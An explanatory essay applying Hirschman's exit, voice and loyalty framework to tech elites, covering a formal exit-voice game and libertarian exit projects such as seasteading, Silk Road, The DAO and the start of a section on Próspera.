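# Exit and Voice: Hirschman's Framework Applied to Tech Elites and Technological Power

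## Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, published by the economist Albert O. Hirschman in 1970, examines what people do when a firm, association or government they rely on gets worse. They can leave by buying elsewhere, resigning or moving away, which Hirschman calls exit. Or they can try to change things from within by complaining, voting, campaigning or going to court, which he calls voice. Loyalty is his term for the attachment that makes members put off leaving. Much of the book is about how these responses affect one another, especially whether being able to leave makes voice stronger or weaker.

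Scholars have since applied Hirschman's terms to emigration, trade unions, political parties and marriages. In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa put the book's citations at more than 30,000. Outside universities, some tech elites (the founders, controlling shareholders and major investors of large technology companies) treat exit as a political programme. They have moved homes, fortunes and companies to friendlier places, or tried to build new jurisdictions. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, one of them, took the word "exit" from Hirschman. Critics argue that such departures make it harder for everyone else to hold powerful firms to account. Both sides can find support in Hirschman's work.

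### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman grew up in Berlin, left Germany in 1933 and became known for his work on economic development. In the mid-1960s he toured projects that the World Bank had financed, including the Nigerian railways. The railways were losing traffic to trucks, even peanuts, a bulky cargo that came from the north of the country, some eight hundred miles from the ports, and should have been best suited to rail. Hirschman could find local reasons for the truckers' success. But competition is supposed to make a lax management improve, and he was puzzled that the railway administration did so little about even its more glaring faults.

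In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), and again in the later book, Hirschman argued that the trucks contributed to the railway's problems. A shipper whose peanuts sat in a siding could hire a truck, and then had little reason to keep complaining to the railway, the ministry or the newspapers. The lost revenue did not worry the managers much, because they trusted the national treasury to cover the deficit. Customers with no other way to move their goods might well have become angry enough to worry them, but the trucks gave those customers an alternative.

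Much in this example depends on the treasury's support. A private haulier living on its receipts would have felt the loss of each shipper and would have had to improve or close. Hirschman was describing an organisation that can absorb lost revenue but would have trouble ignoring protest. He was not claiming that competition fails in general.

### Why economists trusted exit and political scientists voice

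The book assumes that it is normal for firms and governments to decline now and then, often for accidental reasons. They can recover if somebody makes the managers notice in time, and exit and voice are two ways of doing that.

Exit is a simple choice in which a customer buys or does not buy, without having to talk to anyone, and the effect shows up in the firm's accounts. Voice ranges from muttering to rioting. It takes effort, usually requires other people, and is not certain to work. But people who use it also tell the firm what has gone wrong, which it cannot learn from a sales figure.

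Hirschman thought economists favored exit over voice because exit was tidier. His example was Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers, public money that parents could spend at a school of their choice. Friedman described moving a child to another school as a way for parents to express their views directly, and regretted that they otherwise had to work through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might naively suppose that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Political scientists, by contrast, overlooked exit. They studied elections, lobbying and protest, and assumed that anyone who took no part in these was content or indifferent. When they did consider exit, they tended to describe it with words like "desertion" and "treason".

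Exit can also fail for reasons unrelated to its effect on voice. If every customer left at the first lapse, the firm would go under before it could fix anything, and if no one noticed the lapse, the firm would get no warning. Hirschman argued that a firm therefore needs a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns it, and inert ones, whose continued purchases pay for the repair. Exit can also fail when all the firms in an industry make the same poor product. Each firm loses dissatisfied customers to its rivals but gains theirs in return, so no firm's sales fall, and customers spend energy searching for alternatives that they might have spent complaining together. Unsafe American cars in the 1960s are the obvious example, and in that case a campaigner, Ralph Nader, led the public criticism.

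A member who complains without result can still leave, but leaving generally means giving up the standing to complain. Members with some hope of success therefore have reason to try voice before exit. That hope depends on practice. Hirschman regarded voice as an art that people have to develop, and he thought it declines where leaving is always easier.

### The school that loses its best critics

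The book's best-known argument is that exit can weaken voice, because the first people to leave may be those most willing to press for change. Hirschman asks the reader to imagine a public school that gets worse in a district that also has private schools. The parents who care most about the quality of teaching move their children first. Their departure may give the public school some impulse to improve, but it also removes the people who would have fought hardest for improvement had they been unable to leave. Hirschman judged this loss to be by far the larger effect.

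The reasoning depends on a difference between a rise in price and a fall in quality. When a shop raises its prices, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the goods worth the old price. They never cared much about the goods and would not have complained much. The same fall in quality, however, hurts some customers more than others, so Hirschman converts it, for each customer, into the price rise that would have hurt as much.

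Some made-up figures show how this sorts people. Let the private school cost 5,000 dollars a year and the public school nothing. At first a keen family would pay 4,000 dollars for the extra quality of the private school and an easygoing family 1,000, so both stay where they are. Then the public school slips. The gap in quality is now worth 7,000 dollars to the keen family and 1,500 to the easygoing one. The decline has cost the keen family the equivalent of 3,000 dollars and its neighbour 500, so the keen family had six times as much reason to do battle with the school board. It is also the only one of the two that now leaves. (What a family would pay depends on what it has, of course, so the keen families who go are likely to be the better-off ones, and they often have the confidence and connections that make a complaint tell.)

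The decline can then reinforce itself. The school has lost its most demanding parents but only a few pupils, and if it is funded from general taxation, its budget hardly changes. With less pressure to improve, the school gets worse again, and the next most demanding family considers whether to leave.

A less often quoted part of Hirschman's argument considers what happens if the best private school in the district declines instead. Its parents are just as particular, but they have no better school to move to, so they stay and fight to improve it. Voice is therefore strongest where quality is already high, and Hirschman expected this to widen the gap between the top and the rest. He also doubted that families who leave the public school escape it altogether, because they still live among the people it educates. Someone who withdraws from a public good stops helping to produce it but still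 lives with the consequences, which might give a far-sighted parent a reason to stay and argue.

The strength of the argument depends on two things the example does not measure: how much an institution suffers when people leave, and how much those people would have complained if they had stayed. Friedman's vouchers would make losing pupils more harmful to a school, because funding would leave with them. But many discontented parents never attend a board meeting, and if the parents who leave would have stayed quiet anyway, the school loses no voice when they go.

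### The lazy monopoly

Hirschman described a kind of monopolist who mainly wants a quiet life, which he thought was common and too little noticed. Economists usually worry instead about monopolists who charge customers as much as they will pay. A little competition suits the manager who wants a quiet life because it draws away the most demanding and best-off customers, who have the time and contacts to cause trouble. Those who remain have to take what they get. His example was the United States Post Office. People who could afford faster ways to send a message used them, and the rest put up with the mail.

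Hirschman called the result "an oppression of the weak by the incompetent", and thought it could outlast harsher kinds of oppression because some people can escape it. Governments can also benefit when critics leave. Rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and Hirschman remarked that the region's generous tradition of asylum looked almost like a conspiracy to restrain voice. He wrote about states at greater length in later essays.

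The lazy monopoly poses a problem for reformers, since a little competition may be worse than either a lot or none. An organisation facing a lot of competition must improve to survive. When there is none, demanding customers cannot leave, so they complain to the management. A little competition lets these critics leave, but the organisation can survive without improving.

### Loyalty and the threat to leave

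The keenest members may be the first to leave, and in Hirschman's scheme loyalty holds them back long enough to be useful. Loyal members stay longer than they would on a purely rational calculation and, because they want the organisation to recover, look for ways to influence it. Hirschman compared loyalty to the tariff that protects an infant industry, a barrier of limited height that buys time for improvement. By the same reasoning, loyalty is most useful where it looks least rational, when the organisation has a close substitute, because members would otherwise leave soonest. Some organisations try to manufacture loyalty with high entry fees, hard initiations or penalties for leaving. Hirschman warned that those who do so generally want to suppress complaint as well as departure.

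Hirschman argued that the option to leave can also strengthen voice. A manager has much more reason to listen to a complaining member who might leave than to one who never will. The chance to leave, he wrote, makes people less willing to develop voice but more able to use it effectively. His example was Lyndon Johnson's administration, where several officials doubted the Vietnam war and argued against it in meetings, but scarcely any resigned over it in public. The president could count on them to stay, their dissent became a familiar part of the discussion, and the war went on. Customers who boycott a firm also use exit to strengthen their voice. They leave, announce why, and promise to come back when the firm gives in.

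Hirschman's theory does not give a rule for combining exit and voice. Loyalty makes voice more likely and the possibility of exit makes it more effective, but easy exit reduces its use. Hirschman ended the book by calling the best mixture elusive, since an organisation that relies on either response for long tends to become less responsive to it. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose 1974 objections Schoppa recounts, called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", a quantity that Hirschman could adjust to explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can protest as they leave or stay and say nothing. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), by Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues, reviewed three decades of research and found the results "somewhat disappointing" compared with the original insight. The paper attributed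 this to a framework that looks simpler than it is, because researchers have to distinguish several kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they can test anything.

### The exit, voice and loyalty game

Formal models are one way to make Hirschman's slippery concepts more precise. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) treats exit as a costly step that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is the capacity, also costly, to take part in setting that policy and so share in the gains from everyone staying. The model keeps Hirschman's idea of loyalty as an attachment. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) has been more influential and departs further from Hirschman's account of decline. In his account, organisations decline by accident and their managers would fix the problem if they knew about it, whereas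 in this model a government has deliberately taken something from a citizen and wants to keep it.

The thing the state has taken, such as a tax exemption, has a value of 1. E is the value to the citizen of leaving, relative to staying and accepting the loss, which is set at 0. The cost of using voice is c, which is always above zero and can range from an afternoon of writing letters to a prison sentence. L is the value to the state of the citizen's continued loyalty, in votes, investment or future taxes. Loyalty means less here than it does in Hirschman's work. Loyal citizens are those who stay and change nothing, which they do because they have no better move, not because they feel any special attachment.

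The citizen moves first and may leave, stay silent or speak up. If she speaks up, the state either gives way or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then decides whether to leave or stay. This gives five possible outcomes.

| What happens | Citizen gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks up and the state gives way | 1 − c | L |
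| She speaks up, the state ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks up, the state ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A citizen whom the state has ignored will leave if E is above 0 and stay otherwise, so her threat to leave is credible only when E is above 0. The state can foresee her choice. If she would leave, the state can give way, which is worth L, or keep the benefit and lose her, which is worth 1, so it gives way only when L exceeds 1. Clark and colleagues call the state dependent on the citizen when L exceeds 1 and autonomous otherwise. If she would stay, giving way is worth L to the state and ignoring her is worth 1 + L, so it always ignores her, however much it values her. The citizen can foresee all this at the first move, so she speaks up only if the state would give way and winning, worth 1 − c, is at least as good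 as leaving.

For example, a founder might have E = 0.3, because moving to another state would suit her moderately well, and c = 0.2. If the state has L = 2, it gets 2 by giving way to her complaint and 1 by ignoring it, because she would then leave. It therefore gives way, and she gets 0.8, more than the 0.3 she would get by leaving. If the state instead has L = 0.5, it would rather keep the benefit, worth 1, than keep her, worth 0.5. Complaining first and then leaving would give her only 0.1, so she leaves without complaining and gets 0.3.

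A resident with a job, a mortgage and ageing parents in the same town might have E = −0.4. Even if the state valued her as highly as the founder, at L = 2, it would ignore her, because it can have both the benefit and the resident, worth 3 in all. She knows this, and with the same cost of voice, speaking up would leave her 0.2 worse off and achieve nothing. So she stays and keeps quiet, and an observer could easily mistake her silence for contentment.

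Suppose another founder has E = 0.9, with everything else as in the first case. The dependent state would give way if she complained, but winning is worth only 0.8 to her, so she leaves without complaining. Clark and colleagues use this branch of the game to explain why rich people under repressive governments often emigrate when they might have forced a retreat. Following Barry, they also mention wealthy parents who could make a public school reform but send their children elsewhere. Hirschman's school example therefore fits the case where leaving is so attractive, or complaining so burdensome, that people with leverage do not use it.

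### Power that nobody sees

In a longer version of the game, the state first decides whether to take the benefit at all. A state that depends on a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave does not take it, because it would then have to return the benefit or lose her. She therefore gets what she wants without having to use voice. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". They also argue that because money moves more easily than workers do, its owners have more influence over governments, even those that need capital and labour equally. They use this to explain why the US government rescued the banks quickly in 2008 but was slower to rescue the car makers. That example is weaker, since officials also had reason to fear that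 failing banks would bring down the rest of the economy.

All this makes evidence hard to interpret. When someone leaves, an observer learns that leaving was better for that person than staying, but can't be certain whether the state would have ignored complaints or was ready to bargain with someone who preferred to go. Public disputes are also a skewed sample. In the longer game, nobody uses voice if both sides know all the payoffs, so the disputes we see are those in which one side has misjudged the other.

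Uncertainty can make voice worthwhile again. Suppose the first founder does not know whether she faces the state with L = 2 or the one with L = 0.5. Speaking up lowers her payoff by 0.2 but gives her a chance of ending with the benefit, worth 1, instead of her exit, worth 0.3. It is her better choice if she puts the chance of a dependent state above 0.2 divided by 0.7, or about 29 per cent. Sometimes the state will turn out not to be dependent, and she will complain publicly, be refused and leave. The state may also be uncertain about E, and a founder whose real E is slightly below zero gains a good deal if officials believe it is above zero. A founder's loud announcement that she is about to leave is therefore poor evidence that she would.

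### Voice without a way out

The game's harshest result is that voice is useless to the resident because she cannot leave. Hirschman thought nearly the reverse, that voice matters most where exit is difficult or impossible. The disagreement is partly about words. Clark and colleagues count as exit any way in which a citizen withholds her loyalty from the government, including abstaining, moving assets and voting for the other party. Hirschman counts voting to change a government from within as voice. A resident who can never move house but can help vote a government out may therefore have an E above 0 in Clark and colleagues' sense. The figure of −0.4 describes someone who also lacks that option, perhaps because no other party would treat her better, or because the decision-maker is a company in which she has no vote.

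Schoppa also objects that the game assumes people who share a grievance have already organised, or have no need to, whereas he regards organising as central to politics. A lone citizen who protests on everyone's behalf takes on the burden but shares the benefit, so each person has reason to leave the protesting to others. He argues that collective action often starts with a shock that hits everyone at once and that no one can avoid. He borrows the example of a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to raise water charges fivefold. People need water, so they would each buy it elsewhere if they could, but if they have no alternative they may protest in the streets together.

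Clark and colleagues leave the damage that protest does to the state out of the basic game, on the ground that the state suffers it whether or not it gives way. That is true of a single march, but not of a strike or an occupation that continues until the state concedes. If such a protest does damage d only when the state refuses, then a state facing residents who cannot leave gets L by giving way and 1 + L − d by refusing, so it gives way whenever d is greater than 1. Residents can then win concessions without a credible threat to leave if enough of them keep protesting, a possibility the basic game excludes.

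Schoppa concludes from this that leaders respond when people can leave easily, because they might lose them, and when people cannot leave at all, because they protest together. Leaders respond less in between, where enough able and angry people can leave to weaken any common protest, but too few to hurt the leaders. He places school vouchers in this middle range. The claim fits the Nigerian railways and the lazy monopoly well. It needs more support than logic alone where people cannot leave, because they often stay quiet for decades, and repression can increase the danger of speaking out faster than desperation increases the will to do so.

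The game and the school show different effects of exit. In the game, a better way out gives a citizen more leverage, until it becomes so good that she stops bothering to ask. In the school, a better way out for some parents leaves the others with a worse school and fewer allies. Both can be true because the game has only one citizen, who receives whatever the state concedes, while the school example is about what happens to the stayers, the people who cannot or do not leave. Stayers share the benefit if a founder's threat to leave wins a better court or a quicker permit office, but if it wins back an exemption that only founders use, they gain nothing and may have to make up the lost revenue. When a member of the tech elite leaves or threatens to, it therefore matters whether the threat was credible and whether the state or firm depended on that person. It matters just as much who received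 the concession, and whether the person who left had ever used voice on anyone else's behalf.

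## The libertarian argument for exit and the first attempt at sea

Hirschman never settled how much exit an institution needs. In October 2013, Balaji Srinivasan, who had a post at Stanford and had co-founded a genetic-testing business, argued for much more of it. He was speaking to aspiring founders at the Startup School of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in new companies. His talk, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, turned Hirschman's vocabulary into a political programme. The audience roared, according to Deccan Herald's *Disruption, Silicon Valley style*.

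Srinivasan asked whether the United States had become "the Microsoft of nations", a supplier whose code was ancient but whose products people still had to buy. He said Larry Page and Sergey Brin could never have reformed Microsoft by joining its 26,000 employees and pushing for change. Instead they founded Google, which Microsoft then imitated. He saw the same choice between voice and exit everywhere. A programmer who dislikes a piece of open-source software can submit a correction or "fork" it, which means copying the code and developing a rival version. A customer can complain or shop elsewhere, and a citizen can vote or emigrate, as Srinivasan's father did when he left India.

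Exit in this sense includes competition, forking, founding companies and emigration. It can be as large as buying a private island or as small as reading Reddit instead of watching television. The "ultimate" version was an opt-in society run by technology, eventually outside the United States. He later developed this idea into the network state, an online community that acquires land and finally seeks diplomatic recognition.

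A definition this broad is hard to test. Page and Brin gave Microsoft's customers an alternative, but they had never worked at Microsoft themselves, so in Hirschman's terms they did not exit. A founder also still votes and pays tax as a citizen, while an emigrant may stop doing both. The success of one kind of exit is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Srinivasan also used only part of Hirschman's theory. Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control* reports that he told the audience "exit amplifies voice," because voice gets more attention when people are leaving in large numbers. Hirschman agreed that the possibility of leaving gives a complaint force, but he also feared that an institution would lose its best critics, a concern Srinivasan left out. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *No Exit Opportunities* (2024), also finds Hirschman's account more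 complicated than Srinivasan suggests.

Libertarians disagree about whether exit should put pressure on governments or replace them. In 2020, Cato Unbound, the online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book. Thierer, in *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, described companies such as Uber and Airbnb as using the threat of exit to bargain with regulators on better terms. He wanted officials to become more responsive, but Max Borders replied that the point was to make them redundant. Srinivasan wanted exit both to strengthen democratic voice and to let people escape bad policies without getting involved in politics. But someone who opts out quietly, for example by holding Bitcoin, tells officials much less than an emigrant who says why she is leaving.

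Though he did not set it out this way, his case needs four premises: an individual's voice achieves little, governments improve when they compete, people who leave do not harm those who stay, and everyone can in principle leave.

### One vote and one move

The legal scholar Ilya Somin gives the clearest defence of the claim about voice. In *Free to Move* (2020) he argues that a single vote almost never decides an election, whereas moving, which he calls foot voting, decides which government a person gets. In his essay for the Hirschman issue he adds that about a third of the world's people live under authoritarian regimes, and that emigration is probably their only hope of making any political choice. For them the argument is very strong, since they have almost no voice to give up.

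Technology founders reached a similar conclusion by another route. Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer and the grandson of Milton Friedman, wrote in *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009) that the advocacy many libertarians practised was "an utter waste of time". A week later Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), published in the same journal, that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He complained that since 1920 welfare had grown and women had gained the vote, enlarging two groups that libertarians found hard to win over. After an outcry, he added that he did not want to take away anyone's vote but had little hope that voting would make things better.

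Thiel concluded that libertarians should look for an escape from politics in cyberspace, outer space or the oceans. Cyberspace was already open, but he conceded that an escape into virtual worlds might be more imaginary than real. He thought outer space was decades away. He considered the oceans a less certain option than the internet but far more realistic than space travel.

Somin argues that each voter has little influence because millions of others also vote, whereas Thiel objected that voters used their collective influence for things he opposed. A permanent minority may well want to leave, but its defeats show that voice worked for others. Brian Doherty, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, replied to Friedman in the same issue of Cato Unbound that persuasion had brought real if gradual gains.

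People also gain more influence than a single vote gives them by joining parties, unions and campaigns, and rich people can do so by spending money. A founder can hire lobbyists, finance candidates and get a minister to take their call. Members of Srinivasan's circle later became close to the federal government. The claim that individual voice is useless is therefore less true of tech elites than of almost anyone else.

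### Towns that compete for residents

The idea that governments improve when people can leave them owes much to the economist Charles Tiebout. His *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) addressed how governments can learn which public goods, such as parks and policing, people want. A shop can tell what customers want from what they buy, but a sensible taxpayer will understate her wish for a park and hope to enjoy it at her neighbours' expense. Tiebout argued that she reveals her wishes when she chooses a town. Families with children pick one that spends on schools, and golfers may pick one with a municipal course.

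The model rests on strong assumptions: people move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from, and no town's services affect its neighbours. Nobody has to live near a job, because Tiebout assumed that everyone lives on dividends. Each town also has a best size, because some resource in it is fixed. If 13,000 residents want 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, it cannot take in another 13,000 on the same terms, because it would be 400 yards short. Late arrivals have to settle for the next best town.

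Under these conditions people move until each town's taxes and services suit its residents, even if no town changes its policies. Tiebout did expect competition to keep costs down, since an official whose taxes ran well above those of similar towns would lose his job. But his main result is about matching people to governments, and it doesn't prove that departures reform governments.

He accepted that the puzzle remained unsolved for national spending, and he thought his answer applied less strongly to American states than to towns. He also recognised that residents who express their wishes by moving must pay to do so. In his example, lifeguards win higher wages, taxes rise in every beach town, and a resident who never swims must decide whether to leave. If the extra tax were 300 dollars a year and a move cost 10,000, she would need more than 33 years to recover the expense, so the town could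 ignore her wishes with little risk that she would leave.

Libertarians extended the idea from towns to nations. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that encryption and digital money would put the wealth of a talented few beyond the reach of tax collectors, so governments would have to court them like customers. Thiel has named it as the book that influenced him most, according to *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021). In his 2009 essay, Friedman described government as an industry with an enormous barrier to entry, because anyone who wants to start a new one has to win a war, an election or a revolution.

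Defenders of competition have a good reply to the objection about moving costs. In most markets only some customers compare suppliers, but their choices push sellers to improve what they offer everyone. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* applies this argument to towns. Drawing on a survey of more than 500 households, it presents evidence that a minority of informed movers may be enough to put the same pressure on local governments.

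Whether the other residents benefit depends on what those movers are looking for. A town that wants to attract people who compare schools must improve its schools, which also helps residents who cannot move. But if the movers compare taxes on large fortunes, governments will compete by cutting those taxes, and the residents who cannot move may have to pay more to make up the lost revenue. Tiebout's shareholders without jobs resemble technology billionaires more than they resemble other people. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, regards Tiebout's paper as arguably the main intellectual basis for tax competition between states.

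### The people left behind

Srinivasan presented his opt-in society as a demonstration that would leave alone everyone who preferred the old institutions. Tiebout similarly had to assume that one town's services would not affect other towns, but he dropped the assumption later in his paper. A town gains when a neighbouring town sprays its elms against disease and suffers when that town neglects policing. Where such effects are large, he wrote, towns might have to combine their services. A new jurisdiction with loose rules on medicines or banking would also affect its neighbours.

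People who leave may also take their complaints and taxes with them. Hirschman worried about this, but Somin argues that the worry applies only if three conditions hold together. The people leaving must be able to force through reforms that the others could not win alone, they must prefer to leave even though their protest would succeed, and they must have a way out that the others lack. Somin doubts that the first two often coincide, because people whose protest would succeed have little reason to leave.

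Somin's conditions are less demanding than they look, for at least two reasons. First, in the game by Clark and colleagues, a founder who could win may still do better by leaving. Second, reform usually takes a group. Thirty determined families might be able to reform a school, but no single family can, so each may sensibly leave even though all thirty would have won by staying.

Somin's stronger reply is that officials who fear losing revenue may reform without anyone complaining. He cites studies which find that public schools improved when vouchers let pupils leave. But these schools are a favourable case for his argument, because they lose money with every pupil who leaves. A government that loses a wealthy resident may improve its services, but it may also offer the next wealthy resident a private deal.

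### Free exit and no voice

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) makes a careful philosophical case for a world of many communities. Nozick asks the reader to imagine designing any world, on condition that its inhabitants may leave for worlds they design themselves. Anyone who received less than they were worth to other people could leave for a world that offered more, so a lasting world could not exploit its members. Nozick acknowledged that in real life communities interfere with one another, people do not know all their alternatives, and children do not choose where they grow up.

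Nozick's practical proposal was a "framework for utopia", in which people may found communities with whatever internal rules they like, including socialist ones, and members may leave. A minimal state over all the communities protects people from force and fraud, enforces contracts, and can stop a community from holding someone against her will. Free exit therefore depends on a government that nobody inside the territory can escape.

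Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, left that government out of his proposal. In *Patchwork* (2008), he proposed replacing existing states with tens or hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries. A joint-stock company would own and govern each one "without regard to the residents' opinions", and residents who disliked it could move. He described the design as "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'" In another passage, which the Seasteading Institute quotes, he wrote that the state would be run solely for the benefit of its shareholders. The company would treat residents well because it would lose their money if they left.

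That gives some residents leverage and others none. A company has reason to please a surgeon, because it can tax her fees and its rivals would welcome her. It has no such reason to please an elderly patient who costs more than she pays, and its rivals have no reason to admit her. She also has no vote. Kevin Carson, an anarchist critic of the scheme, objects that people without capital would be free only to choose which lord ruled them. Since no authority stands above the companies, nothing in the design forces a company to let a resident leave with her property.

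The sociologists Smith and Burrows take Yarvin's blog seriously because investors have funded related projects. Thiel indirectly financed Yarvin's company, which developed Urbit, an attempt to rebuild the internet with its own operating system, network and digital identities. Smith and Burrows doubt that such projects will ever fully succeed, but think they show how some investors imagine freedom. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* argues that Yarvin has since abandoned his early designs in favor of a populist strongman.

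The claim that everyone can leave is weakest at national borders. A person who leaves one country needs another to let her in, and nearly all habitable land belongs to some state. Somin accepts this and says that technology offers no substitute for physical freedom of movement. He wants governments to open their borders and relax the zoning and licensing rules that stop poorer people from moving within a country. He cites estimates that free migration would roughly double the world's output. But voters in the receiving countries would have to agree, so exit for everyone depends on someone using voice to persuade them. A billionaire can often buy residence through an investment scheme without waiting for borders to open.

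### Silk Road and the return of rules

People who exit still need a way to settle disputes. Farrell's example of what can go wrong is Silk Road, an online drug market that took payment in Bitcoin. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. In October 2012 he was assigning his users readings from Murray Rothbard, an economist who thought markets could replace the state entirely. Ulbricht believed that competition would stop organisations like his from robbing, spying on or killing their users.

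Within months, Farrell recounts, a vendor threatened to publish the names and addresses of users, and Ulbricht tried to have the vendor killed. He paid for several more killings. Probably nobody died. One of the supposed killers was an undercover agent, and no court convicted Ulbricht of arranging a murder. Farrell first wrote that the plots hastened the market's end, then corrected this on his own site. Ulbricht could not take an extortionist to court, and his theory included no other remedy that worked.

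A libertarian can fairly object that Silk Road had no access to courts because the state had banned its trade, but Farrell's wider argument does not depend on the drug market. He draws on the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who held that people can join and leave groups freely only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Without a state that can keep order, people rely on clans and gangs for protection, and those are much harder to leave than a company.

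In *No Mods, No Masters*, the legal scholars Grimmelmann and Sobel argue that online communities that survive and grow beyond a moderate size all tend to end up with a bureaucracy, much as unrelated animals have evolved the body of a crab. Parler, for example, promised users a social network without censorship but was soon removing obscene and abusive posts. As a platform grows, its moderators have more disputes to settle, so they need written rules to settle them consistently and managers to apply those rules.

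A 2025 draft of the paper extends this to schemes for leaving the state. The sharpest example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 and used code instead of managers. Investors voted, and the program carried out the result. Someone then exploited a flaw to withdraw tens of millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency. The code allowed this, so by the fund's own principles it was arguably not theft. Leading developers met in an online chat, persuaded exchanges to halt trading and rewrote the blockchain's record to undo the withdrawal. Most users accepted the new version, but a minority kept the old one running as Ethereum Classic.

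Grimmelmann and Sobel rightly take this as proof that politics came back. But an emergency meeting in a chat room is hardly a bureaucracy, and the minority did get its exit. It could leave easily because both sides could keep a full copy of the ledger, whereas two factions in a town cannot both keep the harbour. The paper is most damaging to Thiel's hope of escaping politics altogether. It does less harm to the modest claim that people should be able to choose among several governments, each with its own bureaucracy.

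### Homes that can float away

Friedman thought the sea could make that choice easier. In *Dynamic Geography* (2002), he argued that governments face so little competition because switching between them is expensive and starting a new one is nearly impossible. He proposed building homes as floating modules. A household that disliked its government could detach its home and tow it to another floating city, and a group that liked none of the existing cities could start its own on open water. Governments would then have to keep their citizens content to retain them.

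This is Tiebout's model with a direct attempt to reduce moving costs. The family no longer has to sell one house and buy another, but it may still have to give up jobs, schools and friends unless they move in the same direction. Friedman also wanted to avoid asking existing governments for reform. In *Seasteading*, Friedman and Taylor (2012) describe reformers as trapped because they want competition to produce better rules but must first change the rules to get competition. New technology would change the conditions under which politicians operate without anyone having to persuade them.

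The economist Arnold Kling wrote in *Patri Friedman on competitive government* that the system would work if the floating cities already existed. But the switching costs that make governments lazy, he argued, also stop people from moving to a new one. Doherty added that seasteading needed the very persuasion that Friedman dismissed. Libertarians were already struggling to find 20,000 people willing to move to New Hampshire for the cause, and persuading people to move to an artificial island would be harder, according to the Cato Institute's summary of his reply. The futurist Jamais Cascio, in a response to Thiel quoted in Isegoria's *The "End of Politics" Delusion* (2009), pointed out that even small groups have politics.

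The libertarian activist Michael Oliver had made an earlier attempt in the 1960s and 1970s, when he planned a Republic of Minerva on a reef in the South Pacific. It would levy no taxes, and residents would buy services from the government. Oliver meant to admit only people who could support themselves and to keep out collectivists. Tonga claimed the reef and took it by force before any society had formed there.

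Thiel brought the new movement attention and money, including 500,000 dollars in 2008 for the Seasteading Institute, which Friedman had just co-founded. Srinivasan also became a supporter, and the Institute promoted his 2013 talk. But building at sea proved difficult and expensive, and Smith and Burrows judged in 2021 that the vision had proved almost entirely impracticable. By then the Institute had looked for sheltered water near a coast, where building is cheaper but a government is already in charge.

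### French Polynesia and Thailand

In 2017 the Institute signed a memorandum with the government of French Polynesia, a self-governing French territory in the Pacific. They would prepare a pilot project of floating islands in a special economic zone with its own legal framework. The Institute said the islands would create jobs and help Polynesians threatened by rising seas stay near home.

Many local people opposed the project. Fishermen protested because they feared losing access to a lagoon where the Institute might build. One opponent compared his community to the Ewoks of *Star Wars*, duped into helping the Empire. An online petition collected nearly 1,750 signatures. The researcher Isabelle Simpson, whose work Grimmelmann and Sobel cite, found that the seasteaders treated the water as empty space, while residents called the lagoon their pantry. The memorandum expired and the project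 stopped.

Grimmelmann and Sobel blame local politics for the collapse, and the timing supports them. The petition alone cannot explain it, since its signatories were well under one per cent of a population of about 280,000, and the project had yet to obtain its legal framework or build anything. The episode does clearly show a fault in the premise that leaving harms no one. The founders wanted to exit their own governments, but they chose a lagoon that residents already used and could not move, so the residents turned to voice.

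Two years later a couple tried living at sea without a host country's permission. Chad Elwartowski, an American Bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived briefly in a small floating cabin off Phuket. A company called Ocean Builders had put it just beyond Thailand's twelve-mile territorial waters. In April 2019 the Thai navy accused the pair of violating the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. They went into hiding, and the navy towed the cabin ashore.

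Being past the twelve-mile line protected them less than they had hoped. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has the exclusive right to authorise artificial islands out to 200 nautical miles. Farther out, the waves are larger, supplies cost more, and a vessel normally still sails under a country's flag. A cabin that no state recognises also has no government to defend it when a navy arrives.

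When Grimmelmann and Sobel drafted their paper in July 2025, none of the schemes they surveyed had achieved as much exit as its founders wanted. Ocean Builders had moved to Panama, where it developed floating homes with the government's consent. In January 2025 Rüdiger Koch, a German engineer, set a record for living underwater when he surfaced after 120 days in a capsule beneath one of these homes. The capsule was in Panamanian waters and therefore subject to Panamanian law.

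## Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras

The seasteaders left French Polynesia without the legal framework they had asked for, but Honduras already had one for projects on land. Próspera, a development on the Caribbean island of Roatán, became the best-known parallel jurisdiction, meaning a territory whose private founders write many of its rules. Some of the seasteaders' backers also funded Próspera through Pronomos Capital, a venture firm that Patri Friedman started to finance new cities. The firm had money from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

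### Romer's charter cities

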